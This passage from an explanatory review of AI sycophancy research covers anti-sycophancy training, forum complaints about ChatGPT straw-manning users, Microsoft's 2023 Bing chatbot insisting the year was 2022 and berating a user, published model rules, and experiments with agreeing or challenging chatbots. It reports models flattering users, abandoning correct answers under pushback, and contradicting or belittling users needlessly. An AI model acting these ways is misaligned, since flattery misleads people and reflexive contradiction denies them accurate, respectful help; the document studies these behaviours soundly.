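The models followed a wrong claim more often if the prompt described its source as more accurate, as one would expect if they treat claims as evidence. The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief influenced the models about equally in both cases, even though separate checks showed that they understood who would see the answer. If they were trying to please the user, they should have deferred less when the user couldn't see the result. So this kind of sycophancy may come largely from giving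 the user's word too much weight as evidence. If so, training a model to discount what users tell it could easily lead it to discount other information in the conversation too.

One study approximated anti-sycophancy training with prompts. One prompt was an instruction to avoid being overly agreeable, and another was an instruction not to change an answer merely because the user pushed back. Neither mentioned other sources, but the prompts also made the models less likely to accept claims from experts, textbooks and other apparently reliable sources. The more a prompt reduced deference to the user, the more it tended to reduce acceptance of these sources, with a correlation of 0.87 across the commercial models. Half of the claims were correct, so some of the updates the models no longer made would have improved their answers.

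This evidence only indirectly supports the worry about training. A prompt can affect a model differently from training. Opus 5 deferred much less than Sonnet 5 to both users and reliable sources, but the two models also differ in many other ways. Isolating the effect of anti-sycophancy training on Opus 5 would require comparing it with a version trained the same way except for that training, which only Anthropic could do.

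The prompts also harmed the smaller models in another way. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to avoid being overly agreeable lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge that involves no disagreement with a user, from 57.0% to 35.9%.

### Room to think again

In the commercial-model experiments, the prompts told the models to return only the letter of their chosen answer. Lee (2026) writes in *Room to Reconsider* that this may exaggerate the conflict between resisting and updating. Lee tested four small open models with replies of different lengths. After each answer, the user said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply before giving its final choice.

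When replies were limited to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers on MMLU and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. The shorter limit had cut the model off before it could find its mistakes. A test that counted only abandoned right answers would have favoured the short replies, even though the long ones gave better results.

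Whether the user's doubt helps overall depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

With the longer replies, Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers right. Out of 1,000 questions, it corrected about 147 of its 340 wrong answers and abandoned about 90 of its 660 right ones, a net gain of 57 questions, or 5.7 points. The user's doubt helps as long as the model's starting accuracy, a, is below the break-even point c ÷ (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. The break-even point is about 76% here. A more accurate model has more right answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to correct. OLMo-2-7B started at 76.6% on a set of science questions,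 above its break-even point of 74.2%, and appeared to lose 1.2 points, though that could be chance.

Lee also looked for a shared tendency behind correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones. A simple classifier was trained on the model's internal activity to predict when the model would correct a wrong answer. The same classifier helped predict when the model would abandon a right answer if replies were short, but with full replies it added nothing beyond the model's initial confidence. Lee concludes that the two behaviours look like a single tendency mainly when a model can't finish its reasoning.

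This casts some doubt on the steering results of Ma and colleagues, who scored possible answers directly without letting the model write a reply. Lee's steering experiment had the same limitation and a similar result. The strongest setting stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning any right answers, but its rate of correcting wrong ones fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model's activity predicted fairly well whether it was right, but not well enough to make selective steering very useful. Steering only when the model was probably right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas perfect predictions would have raised it by 6.9.

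Lee did not train any models, so this does not show that longer replies would prevent the damage done by training. The users in the experiment also gave no evidence, so the models made their corrections by checking their own work, which is not rational updating in Ma and colleagues' sense. It would be worth repeating the training experiments with short and long replies to see how much of the loss remains.

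### Does penalising agreement make a model disagree with everything?

A popular account of this research exaggerates a result from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) and misdescribes the experiment. It claims that a model began to disagree with everything after researchers penalised it for agreeing with mistaken users. That would be reflexive contradiction, a stronger effect than stubbornness.

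The researchers studied five reward models, which score answers, and did not train an assistant. They selected questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers then calculated the average difference in internal activity between replies that agreed with a user's suggestion and replies that didn't, and removed that component before the model calculated its score. They did not penalize agreement.

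This reduced helpful agreement. Fein and colleagues tested each of the five reward models on four datasets, using questions that the model had got wrong and the user had got right. The models adopted the user's answer less often in 18 of the 20 cases. In the worst case, the rate for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI fell from 96.3% to 27.6% on school mathematics problems, while its preference for users' wrong answers rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

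After the change, the models still preferred the user's wrong answer between 11% and 89% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, so they had not started to disagree with everything. The loss of helpful agreement doesn't prove that they learned to contradict users, because a reward model that gave less weight to the user's opinion would also miss correct suggestions. Fein and colleagues conclude only that this method could not reduce harmful agreement without losing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

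The same paper contains a clear case of over-correction, but it concerns length. Older reward models tended to prefer long answers, so developers chose training data to remove that preference. Several newer models now give long answers lower scores even when they are right. The Allen Institute's model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% when it was wordy. Reflexive contradiction could arise similarly if the training data led a model to treat agreement itself as a bad sign.

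One precaution is to include training examples in which the user is right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes 1,000 training pairs, built from general-knowledge questions, in which a user gives an opinion and asks whether it is correct. The better answer in each pair corrects the opinion if it is wrong and agrees if it is right. The data are balanced to prevent the model from collapsing to "always disagree". Ma and colleagues' updating pairs do not quite serve this purpose, because they teach a model to change its own wrong answer, not to agree with a user who was right from the start.

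Most of the tests above could not detect reflexive contradiction, since they start from the model's own answer and measure whether it changes. The SMART test comes closer because it includes cases where the model rejects a user's correct suggestion. But the model had already got those questions wrong on its own, so it may have been sticking to its mistake rather than objecting out of habit. A cleaner test would have the user suggest the correct answer to questions the model normally gets right.

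### The manner of disagreement

Counting changed answers is even less useful for detecting point-scoring, because a model can update when it should and still try to make the user look foolish.

No published study seems to have compared a model's manner before and after anti-sycophancy training. The closest figures come from Shapira and colleagues, who also tested their prompts on requests for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. The prompt against being overly agreeable reduced the average rate of positive feedback from 49.4% to 25.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 42.2% to 29.1% in Qwen2.5-7B. These rates do not show whether the criticism was deserved or how the models expressed it. The same prompt did not make the models any less likely to validate the user's feelings on a separate set of personal questions, so a model can become more critical of people's work without becoming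 colder towards them.

A more direct reason to expect training to affect manner is that some researchers mix manner with independence when they create examples. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a model rewrote its own replies to make them less sycophantic, under instructions to make them "more dismissive of the request" and "less accommodating and helpful". A developer who trained a model on such replies as examples of good behaviour would teach it rudeness along with independence, and a test that checked only whether the model changed its answers would not detect the rudeness.

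Researchers already have the tools for a proper study. They could use the automatic receptiveness score that Isley and colleagues developed to rate a model's disagreements before and after training, comparing only replies that reach the same verdict. The score correlates with human ratings at 0.48, better than the 0.34 of an earlier tool but still far from perfect, so people would also need to read a sample of the replies.

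## What users report and what companies ask of their assistants

In 2026 some ChatGPT users began to complain about how it disagreed with them, something the training experiments had hardly measured. The most detailed complaint is *GPT-5.3 Instant — Sycophantic Contradiction*, a post on OpenAI's community forum by a user whom others there call Istand. OpenAI had added GPT-5.3 Instant, its quick-answering model, to ChatGPT that March. Istand describes carefully limiting claims with phrases such as "some people may" or "in certain cases". The model then replies, in a friendly tone, that Istand is "only half right" because the claim does not apply to everyone, which is the limit Istand had already stated.

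In one of Istand's examples, Istand passed on a person's explanation of their own motive, and the model answered that there could be other reasons. The model gave no reason to think this person had misreported their motive, though people do. Istand objects to the model judging a claim that the user never made. Istand does not ask for agreement, and would be happy for the model to raise a possible problem as something to check against the user's wording.

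In *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a longer thread on the same forum, several people recognised the pattern. One had sent the model a picture and remarked that two characters in a *Death Note* film looked like a singer and the man she had recently been seen with. The model stopped discussing whether the faces were alike and suggested that the user was projecting an attraction onto other people.

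Other complaints in the thread are about warmth. One user preferred the older model's promise that a few weeks of exercise would make them look like a totally different person. A company would want to train out that sort of promise. The thread's title calls GPT-5.2 worse than its predecessor, and one participant remembers it as always contrarian, but nobody gives an example.

### A polite straw man

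A straw man is an argument against a claim the other side did not make, usually a stronger one that is easier to refute. In Hamblin's terms, the arguer adds a claim to the other party's commitment store and then attacks it.

Suppose a user writes that some people may sleep badly after drinking coffee in the afternoon, and the assistant replies that this is half right, since coffee doesn't affect everyone's sleep. The user didn't claim that it did, so the two agree, but the reply makes it seem as if the user has lost an argument.

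The correction is a reflexive contradiction, because the user had already qualified her claim. If she accepts the correction, she also accepts that she claimed too much. If she objects, she has to quote her own message back, and the conversation turns to who said what, as it did in the eristic version of the average-speed example. The words "half right" add some point-scoring, whether or not anything in the model's training rewarded it for winning.

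Neither of the two rates that Ma and colleagues measured would detect this move, and its friendly tone might even get a good score for receptiveness.

Users disagree about the cause. Istand thinks the model misreads what people mean. Another participant thinks it often understands but adds a balancing remark by default, even when the user has been precise. This participant still wants pushback that engages with their reasoning, which they have found can improve it without changing the conclusion. Someone then accused this participant of doing what Istand had complained about, and the participant replied that this was a misreading. So people can disagree about whether something is a straw man even when they can read both messages, which is a problem for a developer who wants raters to score it.

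Istand later added that GPT-5.3 Instant usually argued when presented with a view but became very friendly when asked for advice. Researchers could test this by presenting the same content once as an opinion and once as a question, then counting the objections to each. If the opinion drew more objections, the user's stance would be changing the answer, as it does in sycophancy, but toward disagreement instead of agreement.

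### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe four updates to its models' conversational style in early 2026. On 22 January the company made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational and better at adapting its tone. On 10 February it made the same model's answers "more measured and grounded in tone". GPT-5.3 Instant followed on 3 March, with fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", in response to user feedback. An update on 16 March reduced teasing phrases at the ends of answers, such as "You'll never believe…".

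None of these entries mentions sycophancy, so they don't support the common assumption that training against it made the models quarrelsome. Such training may still have contributed, since OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5 and later models may have inherited some of the effect. The notes also suggest other explanations. In October 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately, and a model that looks for distress might well read feelings into a remark about a film. The company's instructions to present several perspectives could also lead models to add balance where none is needed.

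Oddly, users complained of needless caveats in a model that OpenAI had just adjusted to produce fewer of them. Both accounts could be true if the model adds fewer caveats on average but still adds them at the wrong moments, or if users notice them more when they come with a verdict. The timing may also have contributed to the complaints. On 11 March OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models and moved existing conversations to newer ones, so some people had a model they liked replaced in the middle of a conversation.

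The complaints are decent evidence that the pattern exists, because several people describe the same move in some detail and one of them distinguishes it from ordinary disagreement. They can't show how common it is, because a feedback forum attracts people with something to report, and only a handful posted in this thread, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The posts quote phrases but include no full conversations, so readers can't check whether the qualifications were as clear as the posters remember. Users also can't see how OpenAI trained the model, so their explanations are guesses, though some are intelligent.

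### Bing and the year 2022

An assistant can argue to win even if no one has tried to make it less sycophantic. In February 2023, more than two years before the GPT-4o rollback made sycophancy an urgent problem for OpenAI, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine. A user asked where to see the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened in December 2022. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet. It first gave the date correctly as February 2023, but claimed that this was before December 2022. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it insisted that the year was 2022.

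The user then mentioned that a phone showed 2023. The chatbot suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. It then called the user wrong, confused and rude, described itself as a good chatbot, and asked for an apology. This exchange shows all three faults: the chatbot rejected good evidence, contradicted a user who had been right from the start, and moved from a question about cinema times to criticizing the user's character.

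Microsoft said at the time that long conversations could confuse the model and that it sometimes reflected users' tone. The company soon limited conversations to five turns. The *Avatar* exchange was not especially long, however, and the chatbot turned hostile before its user did. Human writing contains many quarrels, so a language model may continue a transcript with one once it contains a confident claim and an objection. This is only a conjecture about Bing, but it means that a developer who finds contest behaviour in an assistant cannot assume that anti-sycophancy training caused it.

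### Assistants still give way

AI models still give way too easily when users disagree. On 16 November 2026, at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on AI and climate information. The researchers tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly but frequently abandoned the science when a user disagreed.

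In the experiment on disagreement, the researchers took climate answers that 15 models had got right and pushed back by simply disagreeing, pretending to be an expert, or arguing from made-up evidence. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that all 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. The report names only two of the models and gives no individual results, so readers can't use it to compare companies' training. The IBTimes UK headline *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) is easy to misread as meaning that every model gave in every time.

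The three kinds of pressure call for different judgments. When a user merely disagrees, a model has no good reason to give way. Giving way to someone who claims to be an expert is more understandable, though the model can't check the claim. Giving way to made-up evidence is harder still to judge, because any model that updates on good evidence will sometimes be fooled by a convincing fake, and a model that is never fooled may be ignoring evidence altogether. It would help to know how many of the failures involve each kind of pressure.

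The user in this experiment was always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would score best. This design is reasonable for testing settled climate science, but less so for climate policy. IBTimes UK reports that accuracy on policy analysis was only 33.8%, and an assistant that is wrong about two-thirds of the time has good reason to reconsider when a user objects.

Illingworth, dissatisfied that the report did not name the models, tried the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about the climate. He held one conversation for each combination, 27 in all. Only ChatGPT gave way, when it stopped telling him he was wrong after he said he was a scientist. With so few conversations, a repeat could easily give a different result. Illingworth also describes showing an assistant one of his poems, which it praises until he calls the poem trash,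 and then it agrees with him.

Anthropic's 2026 study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* looked for sycophancy in real conversations. It found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. Anthropic describes these two subjects as exceptions. On both, the assistant usually gets only one side of the story and can't look up the answer.

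So assistants yield too readily in some conversations and contradict people needlessly in others. The same model could do both if it learned to add a caveat to every opinion but still gave in when someone objected to the caveat.

### What the published rules ask

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, was in force, with additions about teenagers, when users complained about GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant. Its chapter on honesty and objectivity is titled "Seek the truth together", which comes close to describing inquiry dialogue.

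OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks the assistant to correct a user's factual errors gently. In one example, a user assumes that the Earth is flat. The approved reply notes the scientific consensus and asks why the user raised the subject. A reply that apologises and refuses to endorse a misconception counts as a violation, though it is equally accurate. If the user then gives a reason, such as that the horizon looks flat, the assistant should explain why it looks that way. If the user merely repeats the claim, the assistant should hold to the consensus and add that it isn't there to persuade. OpenAI says such corrections should never become "annoying, persistent, or argumentative".

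This guards well against quarrels, but it goes rather far. OpenAI writes that the assistant's intention in these cases is never to persuade, only to make sure that the assistant and user understand each other. It allows persuasion by request, as when a user says taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change their mind. Walton's persuasion dialogue doesn't require such a request. Mutual understanding is also not enough for someone who has misread the dose on a medicine label, though the Spec's safety rules would probably require the assistant to be firmer in that case.

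OpenAI says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question, so its rule against sycophancy forbids needless contradiction as much as needless agreement. In one example, a user offers a definition of the electoral college and says the definition seems kind of bad. OpenAI rejects a reply that agrees and criticises the definition unhelpfully, and it labels as sycophantic a reply that disagrees and calls the definition great. In the approved reply, the assistant says what the definition does well, suggests what a fuller one could include, and asks what the user thinks is missing.

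The rules for cases where the user may be right are more scattered. The assistant should state its assumptions, ask for clarification when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, express uncertainty, and acknowledge a significant error at once. The examples for the last rule show the assistant catching its own mistake halfway through an answer. None shows a user catching it, which is when the assistant's wish to have been right would do the most damage.

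If the user understands the concern and decides against the advice, the assistant should respect the decision, but it may have to raise the concern first. In one example, a user who has said that saving for a home is a top priority asks for a resignation letter for the next day. OpenAI wants the assistant to point out the conflict before drafting, and treats writing the letter without doing so as a violation. A user who had already thought about the mortgage might find the reminder as tiresome as Istand found the caveats, so the rule works only if the assistant notices what people have already considered.

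OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since then on points that bear on disagreement. On 18 August 2026 it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, though its release notes mention this only briefly. On 29 October it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

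The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec drops most of the detailed guidance on style but keeps objectivity as a default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) connects this rule to growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users.

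The new Model Spec text on advice is more careful than the old. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. For example, it can tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people that they are making a mistake and then letting them make it.

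Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one overall, but objects to the removal of "kindness", "love humanity" and "be curious". OpenAI described this as deleting style guidance, and Mowshowitz replies that loving humanity isn't a style. For disagreement, losing "be curious" may matter more. The inquiry about average speed worked because the assistant asked a question before it defended a figure. A model could still learn to do that from the rules on clarification and context, so the deletion need not change its behaviour. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. Difficult disagreements are usually those where the model cannot tell which side is right.

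Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on rules and more on a description of good character. When users are wrong, Claude should be willing to tell them things they may not want to hear, and should not be deliberately vague to avoid controversy. Anthropic calls this being "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may try to change people's beliefs, but only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and it should be wary of promoting its own views. This allows more persuasion dialogue than OpenAI's rule does.

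When the user may be right, Claude's confidence should match the evidence, and it should examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones. An answer it has already given is presumably a convenient conclusion, though Anthropic doesn't say so. When a user decides against advice, Claude can voice its concern but should respect choices that are the user's to make. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is worse, Claude should say so and then try to fix it the programmer's way.

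Both companies make an exception for certain limits on what the model may do. Anthropic does not want Claude to help build a biological weapon, no matter how good the argument for it seems, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if a user talks the assistant out of its content policy. Firmness makes sense in these cases because someone with bad intentions would bring a clever argument. The same firmness would be a fault in a disagreement about the date of a film, so a model has to learn to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

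### Whether the models follow the rules

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. The broadest measurement is in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 short test conversations written to cover 225 clauses of the document. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82%, GPT-5.3 Instant in 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The older GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, scored highest at 89%.

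The model that Istand complained about did slightly better than GPT-5 Instant, but the difference is about 12 conversations out of 596 and could be chance. More importantly, the test has fewer than three conversations per clause, and Guo and Wolfe report no separate result for sycophancy or disagreement. They describe it as a low-resolution view that uses simple, everyday scenarios. It could almost entirely miss a habit of ignoring the qualifications people attach to their claims, or a tendency to give in at the third objection.

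The sycophancy score in the *GPT-5 System Card* covers only excessive agreement. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) comes closer to measuring the balance between too much agreement and too little. In its test, newer models continued conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, corrected course appropriately 37% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5.

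Anthropic attributed Haiku's higher score to training that had emphasised pushback, and said this pushback could sometimes feel excessive to users in testing. The company reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5 and thought the change explained that model's lower score. Anthropic, which knows how it trained the models, is therefore linking an effort against sycophancy to a complaint much like Istand's. But it published no figures for how often the pushback was excessive or how often the user had been right.

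## Experiments with people who talk to disagreeing chatbots

Some of Anthropic's test users found Haiku's pushback excessive, but their reaction doesn't show whether it helped them. To test whether pushback helps, researchers have randomly assigned people to chatbots that agree with or challenge them, then compared what they believed, decided or wrote afterwards.

### Arguments about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 participants in total. The first involved 1,083 Americans, most of whom discussed gun control with GPT-4o, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). The researchers told the chatbot to validate one group's views, and to question a second group's views and open them up to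 other perspectives. For a third group, the chatbot had no special instructions, and a control group talked with it about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and more certain by 4.04. The challenging chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and less certain. The chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. These shifts are small, but they followed a single short conversation.

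The experiment shows that a disagreeing chatbot can make people's opinions less extreme, but not that this improves them, because the middle of the scale isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Someone who has studied a question for years and holds a firm view for good reasons gains nothing from moderating it.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, is more useful for judging how an assistant should disagree. Rathje and colleagues made two versions of both the agreeing and the disagreeing chatbot, one that supplied facts and one that only validated or only objected. Among people who received facts, those with the agreeing chatbot ended up more extreme than those with the disagreeing one. The researchers found no such difference among people who received no facts. So the chatbots seem to have changed opinions mainly by choosing which facts to present, while people's enjoyment depended on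 whether the chatbot validated them. An assistant that contradicts its users without offering evidence is likely to annoy them and leave their opinions unchanged.

People also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, even though the agreeing chatbots' one-sided choice of facts had made attitudes more extreme.

### A puzzle with a right answer

Political questions can't show whether people end up closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a question that has a correct answer, and began with a mathematical argument about an ideally rational person. This person gives each hypothesis h a probability, and revises it after each new example d by Bayes' rule:

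new probability of h ∝ (probability of seeing d if h is true) × (old probability of h)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If the examples come from the real world, the person's belief settles, over many examples, on the hypothesis that best fits the truth. If the person instead tells a chatbot which hypothesis seems right, and the chatbot chooses examples as if that hypothesis were true, the person mistakes them for independent evidence and grows more confident. Batista and Griffiths show that the probability of each hypothesis stays unchanged when averaged over all the hypotheses people might name and all the examples they might then receive. If 10 people in every 100 begin with the right hypothesis, about 10 will still be right after seeing the examples, though all 100 will tend to be more confident.

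The chatbot harms this person only by letting their guess determine which evidence they see. It need not say anything false, and the person doesn't want flattery and isn't biased towards their own opinion.

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on people by adapting a puzzle by Peter Wason. In the original, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule that produced them by proposing other sets of three. Most propose sets that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12, and so never discover that the real rule is broader. In the new version, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the sets, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. They did the same after each of two further sets from the chatbot.

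Four of the five versions of the chatbot produced these results:

| How the chatbot chose its numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **To fit the person's guess** | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| **To break the person's guess** | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| **From a fixed list of random even numbers** | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| **By its own default behaviour** | 5.9% | +5.4 |

If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", the chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which doesn't. Both fit the true rule, so the chatbot could contradict the guess without arguing or misleading anyone.

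Disagreement clearly reduced overconfidence. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points if the numbers fitted their guesses and fell by 15.8 points if the numbers contradicted them. The fall was an improvement, since these people were all wrong. But the evidence that disagreement helped people find the rule is weak. The difference between 14.1% and 8.4% could easily be due to chance. The difference between 14.1% and the default chatbot's 5.9% is statistically significant only because the researchers had predicted its direction in advance.

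The random numbers worked much better than the deliberate counterexamples. One possible reason is that a counterexample refutes only the guess it was chosen to refute. Someone who sees 2-8-14 can give up "goes up by two" and adopt "goes up by equal steps", which is also wrong. A random set such as 40-12-26 rules out both. More people dropped out of the random condition, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Even if everyone who dropped out of the random condition had failed, about a quarter of that group would still have found the rule.

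This result matters for correcting sycophancy. A chatbot that tries to contradict the user still chooses what to present based on the user's opinion, just as a sycophantic one does. The random list did not depend on the user's opinion, and people learned more from it than from the chatbot that opposed them, at least in this task.

The fifth version of the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, but none about which numbers to choose. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, about the same share as with the other non-random versions. As in the political experiments, the selection of evidence seems to have mattered more than the flattery.

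Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot suppressed discovery, which is true compared with random numbers. But every group received its numbers from a chatbot, so the experiment can't show that people would have done better without one.

### Agreeable advice that moderates decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did include people who worked alone, and its result was more encouraging. The 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks from economics and related fields, such as choosing investments, forecasting the stock market, sharing money with another person and judging public policies. After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, or first talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

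The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and was more flattering than critical on all 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that this would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced polarisation, which they measured as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who decided alone. When they tested each task separately, using a fairly lenient statistical test, the gap narrowed in ten tasks and widened in one. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, and its users were about as polarised as people who had decided alone.

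People with different tastes ought to make different choices, so a narrower gap isn't always an improvement. But on the tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a flattering adviser mentions facts and objections people hadn't thought of, and that this usually outweighs the flattery.

People's confidence in their decisions rose by a similar amount, 0.14 standard deviations on the tasks with a correct answer. Here, people who felt they had made better decisions generally had. But in the number puzzle, people using the default chatbot became more confident even though hardly any found the rule. Researchers could not distinguish these two cases by asking people only whether a conversation had helped them.

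The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The puzzle study compared using an ordinary chatbot with using an unbiased source of evidence, while the decision study compared using one with getting no help. An agreeable adviser can be worse than an independent one but still better than none. The chatbot in the puzzle could also offer little except more numbers, whereas one advising on investments can support someone's plan while mentioning a risk that changes their mind.

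### Advice about quarrels

People who ask for advice about a quarrel often hope to hear that the other person was at fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied advice about quarrels in two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum readers had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's sympathetic reply or a version that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not.

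| Effect of the affirming chatbot, on seven-point scales | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief that one was in the right** | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| **Willingness to apologise or put things right** | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew much more about the conflicts than the chatbot did. In 2026 Cheng and colleagues published a version of the research in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 people. It also found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to make amends.

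Conlon and Schwardmann point out that these experiments compared a flattering chatbot with one designed not to flatter, and had no group without a chatbot. The flattering chatbot may have made people more self-righteous, or the critical one may have made them readier to apologise, or both, though headlines usually blame the flattering one. If the critical chatbot caused much of the difference, the experiments are also evidence that disagreement from a machine can do some good.

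An analysis of the replies suggests how this might happen. The critical chatbot was more likely to mention the other person in the conflict and consider that person's point of view. This gave users something they might not have considered, as the facts did in the political experiments. Simply telling users they were wrong would not have done so.

However, a greater willingness to apologise is not always right. In the imagined disputes, the critical reply at least matched the forum's verdict, but in the real ones nobody had heard from the other party, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. An assistant that automatically contradicted people could score well on this measure by persuading innocent people that they were to blame.

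### What users approve of

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their instructions. The questions included whether governments should ban single-use plastics and whether a four-day working week should become standard. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, keep its position unless the user gave new evidence or a valid reason, and remain respectful. Another was mildly sycophantic, a third was strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions.

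In a separate test without human participants, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the models' answers to questions about common misconceptions. The objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers right, the default with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%. Because the simulated user always argued for a wrong or different answer, the test mostly measures resistance to pushback. It doesn't show how well the objective version followed its instruction to accept good reasons.

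People liked the objective chatbot least, even though it was the hardest to mislead and had been instructed to be polite. On a five-point scale, they rated it lowest for respect, with an average of 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic chatbot. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the default chatbot averaged 4.41 and 4.26.

The objective chatbot didn't change more minds either. People changed their rating of the policy in 36.1% of discussions with it and 37.7% of discussions with the default chatbot. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6% with the default. Disagreement may not explain that difference, because confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic chatbot, which hardly challenged anyone.

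Another 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four chatbots. Those advised by the objective chatbot added about 15 words on average, compared with seven for those advised by the mildly sycophantic one. An AI grader rated the improvement about the same for all four chatbots. The emails may have been too short for better advice to make a noticeable difference.

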